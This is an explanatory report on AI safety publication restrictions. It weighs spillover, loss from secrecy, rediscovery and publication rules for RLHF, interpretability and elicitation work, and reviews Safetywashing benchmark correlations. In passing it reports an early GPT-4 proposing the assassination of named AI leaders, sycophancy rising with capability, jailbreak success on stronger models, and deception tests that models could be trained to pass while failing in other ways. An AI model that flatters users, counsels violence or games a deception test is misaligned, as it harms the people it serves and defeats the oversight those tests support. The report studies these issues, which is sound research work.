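# Do Publication Restrictions Fall on the Alignment Research That Loses Most from Secrecy?

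## What spillover, exposure and loss mean

AI safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident or misuse. Researchers at universities, non-profit groups and AI companies post much of it online, where others test it and build on it. Some of this work also makes AI systems better at tasks unrelated to safety. The people who hold such a result have reasons to keep it private, since publishing it might speed up a dangerous technology or help a rival improve its products. A publication restriction is any step they or a government take to keep a result from the public, delay its release or show it only to chosen readers.

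The damage from publication restrictions depends on which research they affect. A line of research's exposure is the likelihood that whoever holds its results will withhold them, delay them or share them only with chosen readers. Loss from withholding is the safety benefit the world misses because a result is not public, after subtracting any benefit that still arrives by other routes. Suppose the loss from total secrecy would be 10 units for research line A and 2 for line B. If companies withhold 60% of A's results and 10% of B's, the expected loss is 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.2. If the percentages were swapped, the expected loss would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2, although companies would withhold the same number of results, assuming A and B produce equally many.

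If exposure and loss rise together, restrictions do serious harm to safety research, which is a reason to hesitate before tightening them. If one rises as the other falls, restrictions do fairly little harm, and the field can tolerate a good deal of secrecy. No known study measures both quantities for the same set of research lines, so their relationship has to be inferred from arguments, benchmark scores, case histories, and what companies and governments do.

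### Alignment and spillover

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines an aligned system as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. An alignment agenda is a line of research that aims to make AI systems aligned. *Safeguarding the safeguards* also includes technical work that doesn't change the AI system but might stop developers from building or releasing a misaligned one, such as inspecting a model's internals or testing it for dangerous abilities.

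Capabilities spillover is the gain in what AI systems can do, or in how cheaply they do it, that results from safety research. This report follows Guest and colleagues in calling a system more capable if it performs better at some set of tasks, or keeps the same average performance over a wider set. One rough proxy for spillover is the capabilities correlation, which is how closely models' scores on a safety benchmark (a standard test) follow their scores on tests of general ability. A high correlation does not show that safety research caused any gain in ability.

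Spillover can happen in several ways, and secrecy prevents only some of them. Research that explains how a network works may suggest a better design. A method that makes a product more useful brings in money, which pays for training the next, larger model. Guest and colleagues add that researchers may obtain safety funding for what is really capabilities work, and that warnings about powerful AI may make more people want to build it. Withholding a paper stops other developers from picking up the design idea. But the company that made the discovery can still use the method in its own product and spend the proceeds on a larger model. If that company is already a leading developer, much of the spillover may therefore occur despite the restriction.

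Guest and colleagues also doubt that accidental insights from alignment work matter much, since so many people are trying to improve capabilities on purpose.

### Three agendas under suspicion

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which outputs they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs the second scores highly. People are suspicious of RLHF because the same technique both improves products and restrains them. Guest and colleagues point out that researchers have used it to make models write better summaries and decline harmful requests. It also helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell, though Paul Christiano, one of its developers, has defended the decision to work on it.

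Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to try to recover the algorithms the network has learned. The main reason to suspect spillover is that people find it easier to improve a system they understand (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*). For example, the Stanford essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of its input, with "numerous fundamental improvements".

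Elicitation means prompting a model, fine-tuning it (giving it some further training) or adding tools to find out the most it can do. Safety testers need it because a model that fails a test for lack of a good prompt may still be dangerous when used by someone who finds one. It is easy to suspect spillover from this work, since anyone who learns a technique can use it to get more out of the same model.

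### Spillover and misuse

Spillover means that a method makes models better. Misuse means that somebody uses a model, or the method itself, to do harm. People who write about AI call both "dual-use", but the difference matters a great deal for publication.

Guest and colleagues call a finding dual-use when it could help reduce large-scale risks and also speed progress towards dangerous capabilities. The second effect is spillover. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, use "dual-use" to refer to misuse. They worry that in RLHF, whoever picks the human judges and the examples decides what the model will promote and what it will refuse to discuss. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires AI companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology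 and criticism of the Communist Party. Refusing those prompts helps the censor but doesn't make the model more capable, so this is misuse without spillover.

Better alignment can increase the risk of misuse even if capability stays the same. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a hypothetical AI superior to people in virtually every cognitive capacity. An operator who cannot get an AGI to follow instructions cannot use it to seize power, so better alignment helps malicious operators as well as decent ones. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that techniques without this side effect are possible in principle.

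The two can also occur together. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had been trained with RLHF to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. The training had made the model more useful to everyone, including people planning violence.

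Which readers to keep out depends on whether the concern is misuse or spillover. The danger of misuse comes from people such as censors and criminals, so a well-meaning rival developer can safely read the paper. That same rival is the main concern with spillover, because it will use the result to build stronger models. Sharing research only among leading AI companies is therefore a reasonable way to prevent misuse but a poor way to prevent spillover, unless the companies also promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities.

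### The forms a restriction takes

Refusing to publish is the bluntest restriction. The result stays inside the organisation that produced it, and outsiders may never learn that it exists. An embargo only delays publication. Google DeepMind, for example, reportedly holds back some papers for six months.

An organisation can also publish with the details taken out. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. According to one person who knew of past dealings, what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. An evaluator's account of how it got a model to show a dangerous ability would be an obvious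 candidate for redaction.

Researchers can also share work only with selected readers. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend that interpretability researchers first circulate work with high capabilities potential among a small number of trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. Nate Soares, one of the researchers whose opinions they collected, would use "magic coordination powers", if he had them, to create a large interpretability community that shares freely among its members, stays closed to the outside world and commits not to use the research to advance capabilities. Guest and colleagues suggest considering selective sharing for findings with spillover, and name the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as possible go-betweens. But they expect it will often be the wrong choice, because it makes a finding harder for others to check and extend.

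Legal control takes the decision to publish away from the researchers. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, the US National Security Agency is considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see significant findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. The proposals concern cryptography, not alignment, and Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements. But a government that can restrict cryptography research this way could presumably do the same to alignment research.

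A government can also restrict the model instead of the paper. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instructed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two of its models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone until the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later. Such an order leaves published papers available but stops outside researchers from running experiments on the restricted models.

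### Two motives

People restrict publication to avoid hazards or to gain a commercial advantage. The hazard motive is the fear that a result will speed up dangerous capabilities or help a bad user, and it is behind the pause in cryptography. The commercial motive covers more than trade secrets. *On closed door AI safety research* (2025) lists marketing, public relations and worries about regulation among the reasons a company might hoard safety work.

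AI companies also get less in return for openness than companies in some other industries. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on how rarely AI start-ups publish, the AI researcher Nur Ahmed contrasts them with drug companies, which can protect a published finding with a patent. Google patented parts of the design that underlies today's language models, which it had described in a 2017 paper, but another researcher in the report says nobody paid Google for it.

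Safety and commercial interest both give a company reason to withhold a result with large spillover, since a method that makes models better is both a hazard and an asset. An outsider who notices that a paper is missing usually cannot tell which motive was responsible. A company may also withhold a finding that makes its product look bad, even if publishing it would pose no hazard.

This is one reason to keep exposure separate from spillover. Another is that exposure depends on who holds the result, because a university group may publish a method with large spillover that a company would have kept secret. Companies also leave a lot of harmless safety work unpublished just because writing it up takes time. *On closed door AI safety research* suggests that such ordinary reasons likely explain most of the safety research that stays internal today. Nobody is restricting the work in those cases,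 but the rest of the field still goes without the result.

### What withholding costs

Publishing a safety method lets other developers adopt it, lets outsiders find its mistakes, saves other groups from repeating the work and draws newcomers into the field. If the result is software, publication also lets it improve through use. The loss from withholding a result is whatever part of these benefits does not occur. Private circulation, which means sharing a result only inside one organisation or among chosen people and organisations, reduces this loss. So does rediscovery, in which others find the withheld result independently.

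Suppose a company devises a test that catches models lying to their operators, and tells one rival about it in confidence. Two more developers would have used the test had they known of it. One devises it independently a year later and the other never does. The loss is a year without the test at one developer, an indefinite period without it at the other, and the discovery of any flaws that outside researchers would have found in it.

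Findings can circulate privately without anyone deciding to share them. *On closed door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which helps companies whose staff live near one another, but it considers this kind of leakage unlikely to reach AI developers in China. Developers whom leaks don't reach can still rediscover a finding. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, in the story carried by Geo News, that foreign AI companies would freely do the code-breaking research that Americans could not, and one of the story's anonymous sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, an American pause might keep a finding out of other hands for a few months. That applies only to findings that others are looking for, and developers have more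 reason to look for a method that improves their products than for one that only makes them safer.

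## Arguments about whether spillover and loss rise together

If developers look hardest for methods that improve their products, others may soon rediscover the safety results with the most spillover, and keeping those results secret would cause little loss. But the same results may also be the most useful for alignment, in which case secrecy could cause a large loss. Researchers argued about both possibilities in 2023, mostly on the online forum LessWrong and mostly about interpretability. They wanted to know whether to publish, so they compared a result's spillover with its safety benefit. Estimating the loss from secrecy also requires asking how much of that benefit would arrive even if nobody published.

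### The proportionality argument

Hobbhahn and Chan thought it likely that interpretability's potential to improve capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment. A better tool gives its user more insight into a network, which the user can apply to make the network safer or more capable. An interpretability finding might give capabilities researchers an idea, as happened with the language-model design Hungry Hungry Hippos. Interpretability tools might also speed up development, because a developer who can check whether a model has learned a concept needs fewer rounds of fine-tuning to teach it. Hobbhahn and Chan added that a change that makes a network easier to understand could also directly make it more capable, but they knew of no case.

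They admitted that interpretability had produced very few capability gains so far. They thought this was because the tools lagged too far behind the newest models to be useful for anything, which might change once the tools caught up. Neel Nanda, one of the interpretability researchers whose opinions they collected, agreed. He thought the field had done little for either capabilities or alignment because it wasn't yet good at interpreting models, and that real success would probably help both.

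Lucius Bushnaq, another contributor, guessed that to align a language model, researchers would need to understand such models well enough to write one by hand, in ordinary code and without any training, that performed about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He expected anyone with that much understanding to find massive capability improvements, because people had arrived at current designs mostly by guesswork and had probably missed a lot of possible performance. In the discussion that followed, he called alignment and capabilities "all one tech tree", meaning that the same discoveries lead to both, and pointed out that quantum mechanics has no separate branches for bombs and reactors.

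In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) wrote that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But if the field made enough progress to matter, he expected researchers to start stumbling on serious capability improvements before they had solved the safety problem. One reply suggested that companies may turn to interpretability for ideas as models grow. Developers have mostly improved models by trying changes and keeping the ones that work, which becomes more expensive with larger models.

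All of this depends on the same insight serving both purposes. Stephen Casper named several techniques that serve only safety. Dividing a network into modules, forcing its information through a narrow bottleneck or compressing it tends to make the network easier to interpret but worse at its task, so these methods have some safety benefit and negative spillover. The 2023 post *Dual useness is a ratio* argues that RLHF helps a lot with the kind of alignment a company needs to sell a product, but not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligent AI from killing everyone. If that is right, RLHF combines large spillover with a modest safety benefit.

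Bushnaq accepted that some insights help one side more than the other, but he doubted that anyone could tell which ones in advance. He thought people would often find out only years after publication. A researcher deciding today might therefore be wise to assume proportionality despite its exceptions.

*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* offers one way to sort results beforehand, by separating improvements to existing model designs from discoveries of new ones. It argues that most interpretability research probably wouldn't do much for existing designs, because developers can already test a small change faster than current tools can explain it. The post is more worried about new designs. In its example, a team publishes an interpretability result with implications for performance, and the rest of the field, which had treated interpretability as an academic curiosity, takes it up and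 makes many valuable discoveries. Even then, the spillover is only the difference between what those researchers find and what they would have found with their usual methods. That difference could be negative, and the post warns that it is very hard to judge.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention with fundamental improvements, so interpretability in a broad sense has spillover. But the essay acknowledges that the analyses behind those improvements may have been free-form and ad hoc, drawing on intuition and rough experiments, unlike the highly structured analysis that is most prominent in the field. Alignment researchers have put much of their hope in the structured kind, so this example provides little evidence on whether the work that helps alignment most also has the most spillover.

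Even if spillover were perfectly proportional to safety benefit, it would not have to rise with the loss from secrecy, because withholding a result with a large safety benefit can cause little loss. If two other groups are going to publish the same result next spring, withholding it loses only a few months of use.

### Whether others would do the work anyway

*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) gives a reason to expect quick rediscovery. Beren, an alignment researcher, had heard many colleagues describe their own ideas as infohazards, meaning information that does harm by spreading, because the ideas could substantially advance capabilities. When Beren learned the details, the idea had often been published years earlier, with mixed evidence that it worked. Beren compares capabilities research to an efficient market, because so many people work on it,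 with such quick feedback from experiments, that they have already tried most simple ideas. Researchers rarely publish failures, so an apparent gap in the literature may be an idea that several doctoral students tried and abandoned.

This is good evidence that people overestimate the spillover of untested ideas, but weaker evidence about results that work, which are the ones a company has a reason to hide. In *Some background for reasoning about dual use alignment*, Charlie Steiner (2023) tried to estimate how crowded the field is for a result that works. He started from roughly 300,000 people working on AI and 300 on alignment, which makes any one alignment researcher look irrelevant to the pace of progress. But ICML, a large machine-learning conference, accepted only about 50 papers on robustness (keeping a model reliable on unusual inputs) in 2022, so one good paper is about a fiftieth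 of that subfield. Many of those papers offered tricks for present-day products, while someone who expects superintelligent AI looks for a kind of robustness that would matter more for both building and aligning such a system. Steiner guessed that the effective crowd is about ten.

Steiner used that guess to argue that alignment researchers shouldn't dismiss their own spillover. The guess also suggests that rediscovery is slower than one would expect from the number of AI researchers, because only a few people are looking for the same thing. His example is RLHF, which Paul Christiano worked on for the sake of alignment before profit-seeking researchers got to it, even though it was obviously valuable to companies once it worked.

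Another weakness of the rediscovery argument is its assumption that a result is recovered once someone else finds it, since the second discoverer may hide it too. Where spillover is large, every company that finds the method has a commercial reason to keep it secret, so a method could be rediscovered several times without any outside researcher reading about it. Rediscovery reduces the loss only to the extent that the new discoverers publish the result or use it for safety themselves.

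Some people argue more simply that companies do the valuable alignment research internally whether or not anyone publishes. This assumes that most of the safety benefit comes from using a method, and that the users are a few large developers. That is fairly plausible for RLHF, since only those who train models can apply it. It is less plausible for elicitation, because an outside evaluator who wants to check a company's claims needs good techniques of its own. For interpretability, research repeated privately inside a company would not reach the newcomers, academics and outside critics on whom Hobbhahn and Chan mainly based their case for publishing.

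### Insights and tools

A commenter on Soares's post, 1a3orn, thought that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they picture interpretability as a theoretical subject. If one big insight would solve the problem, a small group could perhaps keep it to themselves without tremendous harm. But interpretability is partly about producing software for inspecting and steering networks, and software gets better by being used. 1a3orn's example was PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, which improved because thousands of people contributed code, complained, fixed documentation or rewrote components. In 1a3orn's view, an excellent, widely used interpretability package would need the same kind of contributions, which no closed group could supply.

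1a3orn expected such a package to have spillover and wanted it anyway. 1a3orn compared two worlds five years on. In one, capabilities are six months further ahead, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does so to improve them. In the other, progress is six months slower and the software doesn't exist. 1a3orn preferred the first, but conceded that interpretability must be some mixture of insights and tools.

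The distinction matters for loss because private circulation preserves more of the value of an insight than of a tool. An insight is complete once somebody has understood it, so twenty trusted readers can get most of the use out of it. Most of a tool's benefit comes from later improvements, and withholding the tool stops outsiders from making them. Rediscovery also works less well for tools, because a second group that builds its own private version starts again from a rough first release and has no outside users either.

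You can infer little about a result's loss from its spillover unless you also know whether the result is an insight or a tool. A more efficient model design and a good debugging tool both have large spillover, but by this reasoning the loss is small for the design, which is an insight, and large for the tool.

Beren's account suggests that secrecy can cause large losses even when it covers only insights. The image-recognition network AlexNet drew wide attention to machine learning in 2012, and most of the people who have advanced the field since then were not experts at the time. If only the experts of 2012 had been allowed to know about new results, most later contributors would never have entered the field. Beren makes the same point with Einstein, a patent clerk who could have done nothing if professors at a few elite universities had kept theoretical physics to themselves. Hiding an insight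 that settles a question may do little harm, but hiding one that opens up a field probably does more, because nobody can say beforehand who would have built on it.

Secrecy may do more good than publication for some tests of deceptive behaviour. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that if researchers publish such a test, developers may train models to pass it, and the models could then fail in ways that the test misses. They recommend keeping some tests in reserve. The loss from withholding those tests may be zero or even negative, whether their spillover is high or low.

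### Rules for deciding what to publish

The oldest proposal here compares a result's two effects as a ratio. Gooen and Shovelain (2015), in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, assume that building an AGI takes a certain amount of further research, and that building a friendly one, with values humans would favour, takes more. If people reach the first threshold before the second, the AGI will be unfriendly. If 200 units of general research and 2,000 units of friendliness research remain, the world needs at least ten units of friendliness research for every unit of general research. In their example, a mathematics paper with a ratio of 11 passes, while a rat-brain simulation with a ratio of 6 fails, even though it produces some safety research.

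A later commenter suggested that, when nobody knows where the thresholds lie, a researcher whose own contribution is small should publish any work whose ratio of alignment to capabilities research is better than the average for all future research. This rule can disagree with Gooen and Shovelain's. Take the same 200 and 2,000 units, and suppose that the rest of the field produces one unit of alignment research per unit of capabilities research. A paper worth five units of alignment and one of capabilities beats the field's average but falls short of Gooen and Shovelain's ratio of ten. Without the paper, the field will have done 200 units of alignment research when it reaches the capabilities threshold. With it, the total is 199 + 5 = 204. That is still far short of 2,000 but better than 200, so the average seems the right comparison for someone who cannot change what everyone else does. Gooen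 and Shovelain's threshold is the ratio the whole field has to achieve.

Another commenter noticed an exception to the average rule. Suppose a researcher's results usually beat the average by a wide margin, but one beats it only slightly. Publishing that one brings the deadline a little closer and leaves less time for the much better results to come.

In an earlier post, *A note about differential technological development*, Soares objects to using ratios at all because they leave out the order in which work has to happen. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people working in parallel can do 900 of them, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, and extra staff cannot shorten them. If AGI is 26 years away and a result brings it two years closer, researchers will not have time to finish the long pieces,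 even if the result also completes the other 900 person-years and so has a very high ratio.

A reader asked whether building AGI also has a part that extra staff can't shorten. If it does, and spillover speeds up only the rest, AGI may not come sooner. Soares's example assumes that spillover brings AGI sooner.

If Soares is right, there is also reason to expect spillover and loss to move in opposite directions. He says that work close to the observed behaviour of current models is easy to divide among many people, while work that needs new concepts is not. Research on current models probably also has the most spillover. Conceptual work would then have less spillover, and a delay in it would be harder to make up, since adding people doesn't help.

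Nobody has a reliable way to measure the ratio, and people who estimate it have incentives to get it wrong. *Dual useness is a ratio* predicts that most people who join AI companies to work on alignment will fail to find a project with a good ratio, and will settle for one just good enough to let them tell their friends a positive story. Beren describes the opposite bias among safety researchers outside the industry, where claiming to have a dangerous idea makes a person look clever and responsible, and nobody can check the claim because the idea is secret. Company staff may therefore underestimate their spillover, and independent researchers may overestimate theirs.

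Steiner proposes replacing the ratio with a map of technologies, each reachable from earlier ones. Some of the end points are dangerous AI and others are safe AI. Different groups race along the map for profit, out of curiosity or in blind haste. Steiner advises people with little influence to work out where the dominant approach is heading and do research that favours its safe end points. The map helps a person think through one decision, but two people who draw different maps will get different answers.

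For the staged release that Hobbhahn and Chan recommended, they described a series of channels with steadily larger audiences:

- a private draft for a few trusted people
- a post on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum
- a public preprint
- a conference paper

Foundational insights into how networks work call for the most care, methods that only detect something inside a network call for less, and another example of a known mechanism calls for very little. They also warned that a good record is weak reassurance, since a small number of publications will have most of the effect, and five harmless minor papers are little evidence that a major one will be harmless.

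This advice is in tension with their own premise. If capabilities potential is proportional to usefulness for alignment, restricting work with high capabilities potential will restrict the most useful alignment work. Their partial answer was that most of a project's direct alignment benefit comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics, so a private draft already reaches the readers who matter. Beren and 1a3orn dispute this claim. I think it is behind much of the disagreement over publishing interpretability, since people who trust a small circle to do most of the work will see much less loss from secrecy than people who don't.

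Soares wanted a larger closed community, a network across several organisations, but not yet, because the field still needed to grow. Bushnaq thought preparations such as vetting and confidentiality agreements should start early, even if some of these relied only on people's honour. Such a network would be hard to run in practice. When James Payor, another participant, argued for keeping work within a "local cluster", someone asked how that would operate beyond a single organisation. Payor replied that, without better ideas, he mostly meant a single research group.

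Few organisations had written rules of their own. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the AI company Conjecture, says that many people had written about infohazards on the forum but very few had tried to turn the discussion into a policy.

The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake made the most restrictive proposal, which was to keep nearly all ideas and results about AI in private conversation between trusted alignment researchers. Leake admitted that no infrastructure for this existed and advised people to keep their work to themselves in the meantime. Leake argued that far more people are trying to build superintelligence of any kind than are trying to build an aligned one, so most readers of a published result will use it for the wrong purpose. Leake also argued that almost no result helps only alignment, because a nearly correct design for an aligned AI would still produce an unaligned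 one.

One commenter replied that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If both groups are equally talented, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full time would speed up capabilities research by less than 10%. The commenter concluded that if safety researchers stopped publishing and this slowed safety work by half, the world would lose far more than it could gain. The weak point is the assumption that a safety researcher's work helps capabilities no more than anyone else's. Steiner's effective crowd of ten implies that it can help much more, because people who take powerful AI seriously choose topics that matter for building it.

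Beren would allow secrecy only if a result passes four tests. Strong evidence must show that it advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at a leading conference, that it works on real systems at scale, and that the field does not already know about it. It must also have no safety use. Almost any alignment result fails the last test, so this rule would keep nearly all alignment research open. One person objected that a component of some future kind of AI could be important without working at scale today, much as the first rocket fuels would not have made aeroplanes faster. The same person suggested asking whether capabilities researchers will publish the idea anyway before AI becomes dangerous. If they will, little is lost by withholding it and working on something else.

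Several of the people Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought the question mattered less than it seemed. One contributor, identified only as Richard, would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work and considered objections to it a low priority. Nanda wanted a large field that included academics excited about capabilities, and considered "do no harm" too high a standard for it. He cared more about which projects people choose, because he thought research that would do harm if published was probably not worth doing. Casper agreed that avoiding work that is too risky to publish may often be good, and added that people who do risky work should have no financial stake in the results.

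If researchers follow this last piece of advice, safety still suffers a loss, because a project that nobody starts produces no results to share, even privately. It also never shows up as a withheld paper.

### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much depends on private circulation and rediscovery. For each agenda, let the loss from withholding be

loss = outside benefit × (1 − share still delivered)

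The outside benefit is the value to safety that publishing a result would have beyond the organisation that holds it. The share still delivered is the fraction of that benefit that arrives without publication, through private circulation and rediscovery. The numbers below are invented to show how these quantities combine, and nobody has measured the real values.

| Agenda | Spillover | Outside benefit | Share still delivered | Loss |
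|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-like work | 8 | 6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Elicitation | 6 | 5 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 6 | 1/3 | 4 |

A share of 5/6 could describe a method that would be useful for six years and that somebody else finds and publishes after one. With these numbers, the ranking by loss is the exact reverse of the ranking by spillover, so their rank correlation is −1, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Restrictions aimed at the agenda with the most spillover would then do the least damage.

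The result depends largely on the first share, the share of RLHF-like work that gets out even when a company withholds it. While this share is above one half, RLHF-like work has the smallest loss of the three and the rank correlation is −1. Between one third and one half, its loss is larger than elicitation's and the correlation is −0.5. Below one third, its loss is also larger than interpretability's and the correlation is 0.5. If the share is 0, its loss rises from 1 to 6.

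Spillover and loss don't necessarily rise together even if outside benefits are proportional to spillover. If each outside benefit equals the spillover (8, 6 and 3) and the shares stay as they were, the losses are about 1.3, 3.6 and 2, and the rank correlation between spillover and loss is −0.5. Proportional benefits produce a perfect positive rank correlation only if differences in the shares don't change the order. So someone who believes that spillover and loss rise together has to argue both that benefits are proportional to spillover and that high-spillover work isn't rediscovered or passed around much faster than other work.

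Companies probably withhold more work from agendas with more spillover, at least to some extent. Suppose they withhold 80% of RLHF-like work, 60% of elicitation work and 30% of interpretability work. If private circulation and rediscovery recover the shares assumed earlier, withholding all of an agenda's work would lose 1, 3 and 4 units of value respectively, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.8. Swapping the rates for RLHF-like work and interpretability would raise it to 5.3. If RLHF-like work neither circulated privately nor was rediscovered, withholding all of it would lose 6 units. The expected loss would then be 7.8 at the original rates and 6.8 at the swapped rates, so it would be better to withhold more interpretability work and less RLHF-like work.

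Fast rediscovery reduces both the outside benefit lost to secrecy and the spillover that secrecy prevents. If others find an RLHF-like method after one year out of six, withholding it delays the spillover by only that year. If the same share of 5/6 applies to spillover, withholding the method prevents 8 × 1/6, or about 1.3 units, of spillover and loses 1 unit of outside benefit. Withholding interpretability work prevents 2 units and loses 4. Whenever the same share applies to both effects, it cancels out. The benefit lost per unit of spillover prevented is then the outside benefit divided by the spillover, as in the ratio rule, however quickly others rediscover the work. This ratio is 0.75 for RLHF-like work, about 0.83 for elicitation and 2 for interpretability.

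However, withholding need not remove the same share of the safety benefit as of the spillover. Soares's network is meant to pass on the benefit while holding back the spillover. If it delivered half of interpretability's benefit and its members kept their promises, withholding would prevent all 3 units of spillover and lose 3 units of benefit. That is 1 unit of benefit lost for each unit of spillover prevented, instead of 2.

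The share of the benefit lost can also be larger than the share of spillover prevented. Suppose rival companies rediscover an RLHF-like method after a year, use it in their products and keep it secret. Five sixths of the spillover happens anyway, while outside researchers get none of the benefit. Withholding then prevents about 1.3 units of spillover and loses 6 units of benefit, or 4.5 for each unit of spillover prevented. That is six times the loss per unit in the original example, even though the method and the speed of rediscovery are the same.

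## Benchmark measurements of how closely safety areas track capabilities

Nobody has measured how much spillover RLHF, elicitation or interpretability research produces. The nearest substitute is the capabilities correlation, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated for a wide range of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. A larger model may do better on a safety benchmark simply because it is larger, and its developer can then present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they wanted to know which benchmarks allow it.

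### How the measure works

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that tests with widely spread scores would not outweigh the others. Then they found the weighted combination of the 12 columns on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. A model's value on that combination is its capabilities score.

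A single number can replace 12 test scores only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. They did, since the combined score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The chat models' combined scores, which only have meaning relative to one another, ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct.

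Next, the researchers ran the safety benchmarks on the same models and reversed any test on which a higher number meant more danger. For each benchmark they computed the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores. This statistic ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order in which they put the models. With n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

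This example uses five of the real models and their real capabilities scores, but the two safety tests and their scores are invented.

| Model | Capabilities score | Rank | Test A | Rank on A | Test B | Rank on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 4.58 | 1 | 71 | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 1.10 | 2 | 74 | 1 | 45 | 4 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | −1.86 | 3 | 60 | 3 | 80 | 1 |
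| Gemma-1.1 2B Instruct | −4.07 | 4 | 52 | 4 | 70 | 2 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat | −7.56 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 60 | 3 |

Test A swaps the top two models and leaves the rest in order. The rank differences are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Test A therefore mostly measures ability, although it is labeled a safety test. On test B the differences are 4, 2, 2, 2 and 2, their squares add up to 32, and ρ = 1 − 192/120 = −0.6, so the more capable models tend to do worse.

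Ren and colleagues report the correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure the same thing. Their own ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. They count correlations below 40% as low.

They also correlated the safety scores with each model's training computation, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26 models. These correlations are mostly close to those with the capabilities score. For example, MT-Bench, a test of conversation, correlates at 78.7% with the capabilities score and 79.8% with training computation.

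### Results by area

These are the main figures for chat models.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| | AlpacaEval | 59.9% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 81.2% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Robustness, older text tests | ANLI | 81.5% |
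| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% |
| Robustness to jailbreaks | Three attack methods | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Bias | Three benchmarks | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Model-written questions | −66.8% |
| Weaponisation risk | WMDP biology | −87.5% |
| | WMDP cybersecurity | −86.0% |
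| | WMDP chemistry | −81.1% |

The preference benchmarks reward answers people like. On Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. People tend to like competent answers, so it isn't surprising that more capable models win.

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for a human to check. Its experiments require hard questions, which researchers often take from ordinary ability tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, or QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

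All three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, worked somewhat better on more capable models. Sycophancy, the habit of giving users the answer they seem to want, also increased with capability. WMDP tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical or computer attacks. The researchers count more knowledge as less safe, so its figures are strongly negative.

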